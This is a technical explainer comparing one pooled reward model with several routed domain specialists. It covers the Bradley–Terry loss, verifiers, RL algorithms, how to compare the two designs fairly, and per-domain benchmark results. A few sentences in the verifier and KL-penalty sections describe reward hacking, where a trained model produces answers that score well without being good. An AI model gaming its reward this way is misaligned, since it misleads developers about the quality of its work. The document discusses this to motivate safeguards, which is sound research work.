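# One pooled reward model or several domain specialists: what the comparisons show

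## Reward models and the choice between one and several

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers. Developers train it on judgements about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train the language model to write higher-scoring answers. The method developed around chat assistants, because no program can check whether advice is helpful. Developers now also train language models to refuse dangerous requests, solve maths problems and write software, and what makes an answer good differs across these domains.

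A developer who wants learned rewards in several domains can train one pooled reward model on preference data from all the domains, or train a set of specialists, each only or mainly on data from one domain. The specialists also need a router, which is a rule or classifier that assigns each prompt to a specialist.

### Learning from preference pairs

The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers, with one answer marked as better. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The better answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more. The worse one mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The basic label records which answer is better but not the reason.

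The annotator can also be a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order to reduce position bias, and the developers kept only pairs whose average scores clearly differed.

To turn pairs into scores, most developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score from the reward model, the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$ on prompt $x$ becomes

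$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training makes this probability as high as possible across the dataset, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. A tie gives a loss of 0.69. The loss is steeper when the order is wrong (its slope with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.82, compared with 0.18 when the order is right), so the pairs that the model ranks badly change its weights most.

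The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as any other pair 1.5 apart, so training doesn't fix a zero point, and two reward models trained separately can end up on quite different scales. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore converted scores to ranks in *REWARDBENCH 2* when comparing how different reward models treated the same answers. The same problem arises whenever several specialist reward models provide scores for one training run.

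### Scalar models, generative models and verifiers

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer in a single forward pass. Developers usually build one by adding a single linear layer to an existing language model. The layer maps the model's internal state at the last token of the answer to a score. This kind of reward model takes little compute to run, but its output includes no explanation of the score.

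A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or verdict. It takes instructions, the prompt and one or more answers as input and outputs text, so the developer needs a way to get a number from it. One method, described in *Reward Auditor* (2025), is to take the log-probability that the model assigns to the verdict token, such as "A" when the instructions ask for the better of A and B. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from the company StepFun, describes a generative reward model that compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new one wins. The developers lower this confidence for excess length and convert it into a Bradley–Terry win rate.

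A generative reward model samples its text, so a developer can run it several times on the same answer and combine the results, whereas a scalar model returns the same number every time. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) makes this distinction and adds a hybrid type that produces both a written critique and a scalar. It also distinguishes pointwise scoring, which gives each answer its own score, from pairwise scoring, which needs two answers to compare and so can hardly rate one alone.

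Some developers prompt a general-purpose language model to act as judge instead of training a reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes using this method for chat, where an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3 32B, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.

A verifier is a program that checks an answer directly. In *Olmo 3*, the maths verifier normalises the final answer, compares it with a reference using the algebra package SymPy, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The code verifier runs test cases, and the developers tried both the share of tests passed and an all-or-nothing score as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and needs very little computation. A learned reward model only approximates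 the quality of an answer, so the language model can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which practitioners call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking and the computation needed to retrain a reward model as reasons for not using a learned one on reasoning tasks.

Verifiers and reward models are harder to tell apart when a correct answer can take many forms. An exact-match program may reject a right answer because of its notation. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) handles such cases in maths, logic and science with domain-specific models trained to predict whether an answer means the same as the reference. These models learn from correct-or-incorrect labels instead of preferences, but like any learned model, they can make mistakes.

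### One step of reinforcement learning

The policy is the language model being trained against the reward. In each training step, the policy samples several answers to each prompt in a batch, the reward model or verifier scores every answer, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then answers the next batch.

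Suppose a policy samples four answers to the prompt "How should I prepare for a first job interview?" and a reward model scores them 2.1, 1.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting the mean of 1.0 leaves +1.1, +0.3, −0.6 and −0.8. These differences, called advantages, determine whether training raises or lowers each answer's probability, and how strongly. An answer becomes more likely if it scores above the mean for its prompt, whatever its raw score.

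Three algorithms recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in what they compare an answer with:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the expected reward, uses that prediction as the baseline, and clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipping but drops the second network, taking the group mean as the baseline and, in its original form, dividing by the group's standard deviation.
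- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer with the mean of the other answers to the same prompt, so the first answer above would get 2.1 − 0.63 = 1.47.

All three work with a reward from any source. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, mistakenly describes GRPO as avoiding the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* used GRPO with learned reward models on general prompts and with verifiers on reasoning prompts.

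Many set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far their output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The penalty helps against reward hacking, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data.

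The compute needed to serve a reward model depends on how many answers it has to score, and that number adds up quickly. *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 scores per step. For its human-preference tasks, *Step 3.5 Flash* sampled 8 answers to each of 512 prompts, or 4,096 answers per round of sampling.

Best-of-N uses a reward model without training the policy. It samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With the four scores above, best-of-4 returns the first answer. Best-of-N depends only on which answer ranks first, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores, so a reward model can work well for one and less well for the other.

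### The two designs on one batch

Now let the batch hold four prompts, one from each domain, with four answers to each. Both designs have to produce sixteen scores.

| Prompt | Pooled design | Specialist design | Possible verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should I prepare for a first job interview? | Pooled model | Chat specialist | None |
| How can I get into my neighbour's email account? | Pooled model | Safety specialist | None |
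| What is the sum of the first 50 odd numbers? | Pooled model | Maths specialist | Compare with 2,500 |
| Write a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order. | Pooled model | Code specialist | Run test cases |

In the pooled design, all sixteen answers go to the same reward model. In the specialist design, the router between the policy and the reward models reads the prompt, picks a specialist, and sends all four answers to that specialist.

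Since one specialist scores the whole group, subtracting the group mean removes any difference in zero point between specialists. It does not remove a difference in spread. If the code specialist's scores range over ten points and the chat specialist's over one, coding prompts will push the policy about ten times as hard unless the developer also divides by the standard deviation or rescales the scores beforehand. (*Olmo 3* leaves out the division, but all its rewards lie between 0 and 1.)

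The simplest way to route prompts to reward models is to label them. *DeepSeek-R1* assigns every general prompt to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model applies. This works in training because the developer knows where each prompt came from. A system that runs best-of-N on live user requests has no such labels, so it needs a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. Studies often assume oracle routing, in which every prompt reaches the right specialist, and this gives specialists their best possible score.

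*Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (Namgoong, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to use a router in reward modeling. In the first, an external router chooses among fully separate reward models. In the second, the specialists are adapters, small sets of extra weights that the system swaps in and out of one shared language model. In the third, the router is inside a single reward model and sends each input to a few of its internal sub-networks. This third version trains on all the data together, so it counts as a pooled model even though it has a router.

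Some prompts belong to two domains. A request for a program that secretly records a colleague's keystrokes, for example, is both a coding task and harmful. A code specialist trained only to reward working code may give its top score to the program that works best. The developer can send such prompts to the safety specialist, or run both specialists and combine their scores. Combining them makes the scores' zero points and spreads matter again.

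Specialist reward models can differ in size or form. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a helpfulness reward model with 70 billion parameters and a safety reward model with 8 billion.

Either design can be combined with verifiers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes the common practice of using verifiers for reasoning tasks and a learned reward model for open-ended conversation. If verifiers cover the last two rows of the table, the choice between one reward model and several matters only for the first two rows and for anything the verifiers don't check, such as whether the explanation around a correct answer is clear.

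### Why pooling might help, and why it might hurt

The main argument for pooling is that it gives the reward model more training data. Preference pairs are expensive to collect, and a few thousand from one domain give a specialist little to learn from. A pooled model also trains on pairs from every other domain. Some of that training should carry over, because many of the flaws that make an answer bad are the same in every domain, such as ignoring the question, contradictions and false statements. A pooled model also covers a broader range of prompts, which matters when a request fits none of the specialists' domains.

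Pooling also risks interference, a loss of accuracy in one domain caused by training on another. Labelling rules can conflict. An annotator following a helpfulness guideline marks the fuller answer as better, while one following a safety guideline may mark the refusal. The part of the response being judged can also differ. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness model assesses only the final summary that the user reads, while the safety model assesses the whole response, including the reasoning before the summary.

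Unequal data shares also cause problems. If nine pairs in ten come from chat, chat dominates the average loss, and training can lower that loss while the model still ranks code poorly. One set of weights also has to hold the criteria of every domain, and a small model may lack the capacity. (On the gradient account, interference occurs when updates from two domains pull the same weights in opposite directions.) Namgoong and colleagues add the practical objection that a new domain means retraining the pooled model from scratch, while a specialist design needs one more specialist and a retrained router.

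These objections don't necessarily require separate models. A developer can sample the scarce domains more often or start from a larger language model. Conflicting rules cause problems mainly when prompts look alike. A pooled model can in principle learn to score refusals higher for a request to break into an email account and full answers higher for a question about job interviews, because the two prompts are easy to tell apart. Ambiguous prompts are harder, such as a question about how phishing emails work, which might come from a worried employee or an attacker.

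## How to compare one pooled model with several specialists

Pooling domains can help a reward model through shared training and hurt it through interference. Which effect is larger depends on the data, the base model and the model's size, so a developer has to train both a pooled model and a set of specialists and compare their accuracy. Accuracy is usually the share of test items on which the reward model gives the better answer the highest score. A difference in accuracy is informative only if the two designs differ in little besides how they divide the data.

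### What to hold fixed

The base model, meaning the language model that the developer turns into a reward model, can matter more than the division of the data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from two base models. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7% on maths and 89.6% on safety, while the one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% and 79.8%. A maths specialist built on Qwen could therefore beat a pooled model built on Llama even if specialising did nothing. (Specialists do let a developer choose the best base model for each domain. That is a real advantage, but it needs its own experiment.)

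The total data should also match, with each of the pooled model's preference pairs going to exactly one specialist. The pooled model then sees more pairs than any single specialist, which is the advantage that pooling is meant to bring. To learn whether a gain comes from the number of pairs or their variety, the developer can train an extra pooled model on a random sample of the pool the size of one specialist's dataset. Malik and colleagues trained on one collection of 270,000 pairs, another of 80,000, and both together. The combination had the best average for every base model on which they tried all three. But it also had the most pairs, and they found that cutting the collections down lowered accuracy, so their result can't show whether the gain came from variety or quantity.

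Tuning covers choices such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A reasonable budget is ten settings for each specialist and ten for a pooled model of the same size. The two sides then use about the same compute, because the specialists' datasets add up to the pooled one. The specialists still get a separate setting for each domain, and the nearest equivalent for a pooled model is a separate weight on each domain's data.

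### Matching the sizes

Suppose there are K specialists with N parameters each. Comparing them with a pooled model tests different things depending on whether the pooled model has N parameters, the same as each specialist, or KN, the same as all of them combined.

| Pooled model | What matches the K specialists | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Size N | Compute per answer, apart from the router | If each answer can pass through only N parameters, does dividing the data raise accuracy? |
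| Size KN | Parameters held in memory | If memory is the limit, are K small models better than one large model? |

*Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction between a limit on latency and a limit on memory.

The amount of compute given to each specialist can change whether the pooled model or the specialists do better. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained vision networks on five tasks, including depth estimation and edge detection. A network that handled all five had a total loss 19% worse than five single-task networks of its own size, but 0.34% better than five networks that each had a fifth of its compute. A vision system runs all five tasks on every image, so five full-size networks use five times the compute. A routed reward system runs only one specialist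 per answer, so the 19% comparison is the closer analogy when compute is the limit.

Network size also changed which tasks helped each other. When Standley and colleagues repeated their two-task experiments with a larger network, the gains and losses were almost uncorrelated with those from the smaller network, with a correlation of 0.08. A test on small reward models is therefore weak evidence about large ones.

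The router experiment by Namgoong and colleagues compares pooled and specialist models at matched compute per answer and at matched memory. The specialists were slightly ahead when compute per answer matched. Five specialists and a router, with 1,110 million parameters in total, averaged 70.0% accuracy, while a pooled model of 185 million, about the size of one specialist, averaged 69.5%. When memory matched, a pooled model of 435 million parameters averaged 69.7%, ahead of a set of smaller specialists that totaled 420 million with their router and averaged 68.5%. Namgoong and colleagues treat differences under 2 points, which include both of these, as statistically similar.

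### The models to train

With four domains, a minimal experiment needs six reward models:

- a specialist for each of the four domains
- a pooled model trained on all the pairs with equal weight
- a pooled model trained on the same pairs with tuned domain weights

The last model minimises a weighted sum of the domain losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_d w_d \sum_{i \in d} \mathcal{L}_i$$

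where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on pair $i$ and $w_d$ is the weight on domain $d$. Setting every $w_d$ to 1 gives the plain pooled model, in which large datasets dominate. With nine chat pairs for every code pair, a weight of 9 on code would balance the two, though balance isn't necessarily best. *AutoMixAlign* (2025), which studies the same problem when training a policy directly on preference pairs, points out that equal weights can favour tasks that are easy to learn over harder ones. The developer has to try several sets of weights and choose between them on validation data. If the experiment leaves out this model, a win for the specialists may only mean that the pooled data had a poor balance.

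Weighting the training pairs can make a large difference. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on about 155,000 human preference pairs from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Its loss on held-out maths, science and coding pairs was 0.6631, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by scoring both responses in every pair equally. They then learned a weight for each training pair by calculating how changing it would affect the loss on a separate target set of 6,796 pairs from those subjects. Retraining on the same Arena pairs with the learned weights lowered the held-out loss to 0.5572. Accuracy need not have risen in proportion, since the loss also falls when a model becomes less confident about pairs it ranks wrongly.

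A fair comparison would need to adapt this method in two ways. Driss and colleagues aimed the weights only at technical subjects, which makes the result something like a specialist trained on general data. For a pooled model, the target set should contain every domain in the proportions expected in use. The specialists should also get the target pairs, for training or tuning, because those pairs count as data. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, so a developer may be able to save compute by tuning the weights on a small model.

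### Accuracy after routing

Each specialist needs a score on every domain, including those it never trained on, because the off-domain scores determine how much accuracy is lost when an example is routed to the wrong specialist. The table below uses invented accuracies, in per cent, for a workload that is 40% chat and 20% each safety, maths and code.

| Reward model | Chat | Safety | Maths | Code |
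|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat specialist | 78 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Safety specialist | 62 | 90 | 52 | 52 |
| Maths specialist | 60 | 54 | 80 | 68 |
| Code specialist | 58 | 54 | 70 | 82 |
| Pooled, equal weights | 77 | 88 | 77 | 79 |
| Pooled, tuned weights | 78 | 88 | 78 | 80 |

Let $s_d$ be domain $d$'s share of prompts, $a_d$ the accuracy of its own specialist, and $b_d$ the average accuracy of the other specialists on that domain. If the router sends a fraction $e$ of prompts to a wrong specialist, chosen evenly among the others, the accuracy of the whole system is

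$$A_{\text{routed}} = \sum_d s_d\big((1-e)\,a_d + e\,b_d\big)$$

Write $A$ for the weighted average of the $a_d$, which is the accuracy under oracle routing, and $B$ for the weighted average of the $b_d$. The formula then shortens to $A_{\text{routed}} = A - e(A - B)$. The specialists' advantage over a pooled model with accuracy $P$ disappears when the two are equal, which happens at

$$e^* = \frac{A - P}{A - B}$$

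In the example, $A$ is 81.6, and $P$ is 79.6 when the pooled model uses equal weights. The off-domain averages are 60, 56, 60 and 60, so $B$ is 59.2. The break-even error rate is 2.0/22.4, or about 8.9%. With a 5% routing error rate, the specialists keep 0.9 points of their 2-point advantage. With a 10% rate, they fall slightly behind the pooled model. Tuning the weights raises $P$ to 80.4 and lowers the break-even rate to 5.4%.

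A single error rate doesn't show which mistakes the router makes. In this example, sending maths prompts to the code specialist lowers accuracy on them by 10 points, while sending safety prompts there lowers it by 36. If the developer knows the fraction $q_{dj}$ of domain $d$'s prompts that go to specialist $j$, and that specialist's accuracy $a_{jd}$ on the domain, the more exact formula is $\sum_d s_d \sum_j q_{dj}\,a_{jd}$. This formula assumes that misrouted prompts are typical of their domain, but they're likely to be the ambiguous ones, so the final comparison should run the real router on the test set and score the whole system.

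When domains are clearly separated, a router can choose the right specialist almost every time. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, trained a small classifier to choose between five adapters for a policy, and it identified the domain of 99.70% of prompts. Errors on the other 0.3% would lower the score by less than a tenth of a point in the invented example. But the five domains came from five quite different datasets, such as school maths problems and medical exam questions. On prompts that combined a maths problem with an unrelated yes/no question, choosing one adapter for the whole prompt gave 63.9% accuracy on the yes/no part. A router that could switch adapters within the prompt reached 73.0%, with slightly lower accuracy on the maths. Molavi and colleagues were routing between policies, but a reward system that picks one specialist per prompt has the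 same limitation.

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes a router that uses the prompt and both answers to predict which reward model will rank the answers correctly, instead of predicting the domain. For that kind of router, $e$ has no clear meaning, and only the accuracy of the whole system is worth reporting.

### How large a difference has to be

Test items are a sample of the prompts that the developer could have used, and another sample would give another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items as

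$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The maths section of Malik and colleagues' benchmark has 183 items. At 70% accuracy, its standard error is about 3.4 points, so the 95% interval extends nearly 7 points either side. With 42 items and 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 7.6 points and the interval extends 15 points either side. RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, has 129 chat prompts and 228 code prompts, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). With one item per prompt and 70% accuracy, the standard errors are 4.0 points for chat and 3.0 for code.

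The formula underestimates the standard error when items come in related groups, such as several pairs built from one prompt. Miller recalculated the standard error to account for this grouping on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, and it rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

The standard error of the difference between two models tested on separate items is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. With 183 items and about 70% accuracy, that is 4.8 points, so the gap has to exceed 9 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. In one of Malik and colleagues' results, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base, maths accuracy was 66.7% with the smaller data collection alone and 61.7% with the combined data. That drop is nine items, or about one standard error, which is too small to establish interference.

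Testing both models on the same items allows a sharper, paired test. Some items are hard for every model and some are easy, and this variation cancels when the developer subtracts one model's result from the other's item by item. Suppose the pooled model ranks 128 of 183 items correctly and the specialist 137, a gap of 4.9 points. Both are right on 123 items and both wrong on 41. On the other 19, the specialist alone is right 14 times and the pooled model alone 5 times. If $n_S$ and $n_P$ are those last two counts, the paired standard error is

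$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{n_S+n_P}{n} - \left(\frac{n_S-n_P}{n}\right)^2}$$

which comes to 2.4 points. The gap is now 2.1 standard errors and passes the 5% test. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 4.7 and a gap of only 1.05, with no change in either model's answers.

The paired calculation needs item-level results, which many reports don't publish. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which gives a rule of thumb when item-level results are missing. By that rule, a 2-point difference at 70% accuracy needs about 2,000 items per domain to reach significance, and about 4,000 for a good chance of detecting it. Wang's data come from models answering questions, and two scalar reward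 models trained from the same base may agree more often, which would reduce the number of items needed. Sampling adds noise to a generative reward model's verdicts, and averaging several verdicts per item reduces it.

Training is also random, because the random seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights, so a different seed gives a slightly different model. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions, whose scores for the same answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a 20-point scale. Some of that variation is a harmless shift in zero point, but the models also disagreed about which answer was better. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning language models, the variation between seeds was about twice the sampling error on a 1,000-item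 test. Pairing by item doesn't remove this variation. The developer should train each design with several seeds, perhaps five, and report the spread alongside the item-level error.

Testing each domain separately also makes a false alarm more likely. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

### Common faults in published comparisons

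Many models described as specialists were trained on a mixture of domains with one weighted more heavily, as were the helpfulness and safety models for Meta's Llama 2. This can be a sensible design, because a little data from other domains makes routing mistakes less harmful. But if such a model beats a pooled one, the result supports weighting the data differently for each domain and provides little evidence on whether to keep the domains separate.

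The designs often differ in tuning as well. If only the reasoning specialist gets a particular fine-tuning method, as could happen with the domain-specific methods in *Tiny Reward Models* (2025), a difference in results could come from either the method or the specialisation.

Choosing the best run on the test set inflates its score. Suppose nine runs are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the nine will score about 1.5 points above their true accuracy, while the best of three will score about 0.8 above. A design with nine runs would therefore appear more than half a point better than an equally good design with three. Malik and colleagues report, for each combination of base model and data, the model that scored highest on the benchmark itself across settings and seeds. Those figures help show what the benchmark can measure, but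 they are too inflated for comparing designs. Driss and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate pairs for learning the weights, deciding when to stop training, and testing.

Some researchers also mistake data sources for domains. Malik and colleagues' two data collections each cover several subjects, so a model trained on one of them isn't a specialist in this report's sense. Namgoong and colleagues call their five datasets domains, but the datasets also differ in who wrote the answers and how they were judged, and a reward model can gain accuracy by learning the habits of each dataset's writers and judges. Two of the five datasets could hardly distinguish the designs, because every model scored about 50% (chance level) on HellaSwag (a sentence-completion dataset) and above 99% on Dahoas. The differences in the five-dataset average therefore come almost entirely from the other three.

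Some experiments that seem relevant don't train a reward model. *To Mix or To Merge* (Wang, Long and Tang, 2026) compared one policy trained on maths, coding, science and instruction following with four single-domain policies merged into one. Mixed training gave comparable results in a third of the computing time, with little interference between domains. This result may not apply to reward models, because they learn from different signals than policies do, and every reward in this experiment came from a verifier.

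## What RewardBench-style leaderboards show by domain

Public leaderboards rarely allow a fair comparison, because each developer chose its own base model, data and tuning. But they report accuracy by domain for dozens of reward models on the same test items, and the paper behind one leaderboard includes controlled training runs.

### What the three benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt and two answers, one of which is better for a reason that people have checked, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. Random scoring would give 50%. The four main sections are Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and answers that look good but miss the instruction), Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning combines 447 maths items with 984 coding items and gives the two subjects equal weight. The Reasoning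 score is therefore little help in finding a code specialist, because a reward model with 100% on maths and 80% on code gets the same score as one with 80% on maths and 100% on code.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) scores maths and code separately and is designed to stop reward models from succeeding on style alone. In earlier benchmarks, a strong language model often wrote the better answer and a weak one the worse answer, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, right and wrong. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" score is accuracy on the three comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate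 style.

In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy that said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. The model therefore narrowly passed the comparison between answers of similar length but failed when the wrong answer was longer.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The exception is a domain called Ties, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow" that have several right answers. To do well on Ties, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores.

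| Benchmark | Domains, with number of items | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740), Reasoning (1,431) | 50% |
| RM-Bench | Chat (129), Safety (441), Maths (529), Code (228) | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality (475), Precise instruction following (160), Maths (183), Safety (450), Focus (495), Ties (102) | 25%, except Ties |

Focus tests whether an answer addresses the user's question. Precise instruction following tests whether an answer follows constraints such as avoiding the letter "u". The overall RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, and Ties has fewer items than Focus, so one Ties item counts nearly five times as much as one Focus item.

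Scores on two-answer and four-answer items aren't comparable. A reward model that scores the right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time would score it above three wrong ones only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They share the same right answer, so the real figure would be somewhat higher. The four-answer format is one reason reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

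The benchmarks also cover different domains, and the same domain name can refer to different skills. RewardBench 2 has no code domain. Chat in RM-Bench means spotting factual errors, which is closer to Factuality in RewardBench 2 than to Chat in RewardBench. In the Safety sections of RewardBench and RM-Bench, about a third of the items are harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and refusing is the wrong answer. RewardBench 2 describes each of its safety items as having one answer that declines and three that comply. A safety specialist that had only learned to reward refusals could therefore do well on RewardBench 2 and fail about a third of the safety items on the other two.

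### Artefacts and saturation

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) argues that the original RewardBench can no longer separate the best reward models. In its maths items, the right answers put the final result inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could pass these items by preferring the box, without checking any maths. A maths specialist trained on data that also boxed the correct results would score higher without being better at judging maths. GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some of the Chat Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. The top scores have also passed 95%, which leaves little room for one design to beat another.

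High scores on RewardBench are also a weak guide to performance on other benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that models scoring above 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably do better elsewhere than models scoring about 80. One of their own reward models, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 90.3 on RewardBench against 95.1 for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, but beat it on five of the six other benchmarks. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned their reward models towards RewardBench, because RewardBench scores predicted RewardBench 2 scores less well for other developers' models than for the models Malik and colleagues trained themselves.

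Scores on RM-Bench have also risen sharply. In 2024, the reward model with the highest average scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is below chance. In 2025, the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 93.5% on them and 96.0% overall.

### The leaders in each column

The reward model with the best average is seldom the best in every domain. In the 2024 RM-Bench results from Liu, Yao and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 70.1%, but led only in safety. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model whose own output probabilities serve as the score, beat it by 9 points on chat. InternLM2-7B-Reward beat it by nearly 11 points on maths, and Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward by 5 on code. Using the best model for each domain would have raised the average to 76.3%. That figure overstates the benefit of routing, since it takes the best of 20 models in each domain and one of those winners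 has 340 billion parameters. Less than a year later, a single pooled model with 8 billion parameters scored almost 20 points above the 76.3% average.

That model belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained these scalar reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They also released an experimental version, called "40M" after the size of the full collection, which adds pairs whose labels they judged wrong and reversed. In the table below, the column for the other models comes from results Malik and colleagues published at ICLR 2026.

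| RewardBench 2 domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Its 40M version | Best model outside the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.9 | 87.2 (LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b) |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 67.8 | 61.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Maths | 77.6 | 83.1 | 89.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Safety | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.9 (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2) |
| Focus | 98.4 | 99.2 | 97.6 (URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B) |
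| Ties | 81.2 | 83.9 | 90.6 (LMUnit-llama3.1-70b) |
| Average | 84.1 | 86.5 | 82.1 (LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b) |

The standard version has the best average in the ICLR table but leads in only two of the six domains, while the 40M version leads in four. Some of these leads are tiny. In safety, the gap between 96.7 and 96.9 is about one item. A Stanford database holds item-level results from 188 models on Malik and colleagues' benchmark, so a developer can run a paired test on a gap like this.

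The largest deficit is in maths, where Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost 7 points ahead of the 40M version. Gemini is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, so its lead doesn't come from specialising in maths. It may come from reasoning before giving a verdict. Results on JudgeBench, which consists of answer pairs from difficult tests, also suggest this. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, scores 100% on coding and 89.8% on reasoning, compared with 85.7% and 78.6% for the 40M version. On knowledge questions, however, the 40M version leads by 79.9% to 67.5%. Part of the apparent difference between domains is therefore a difference between generative and scalar models.

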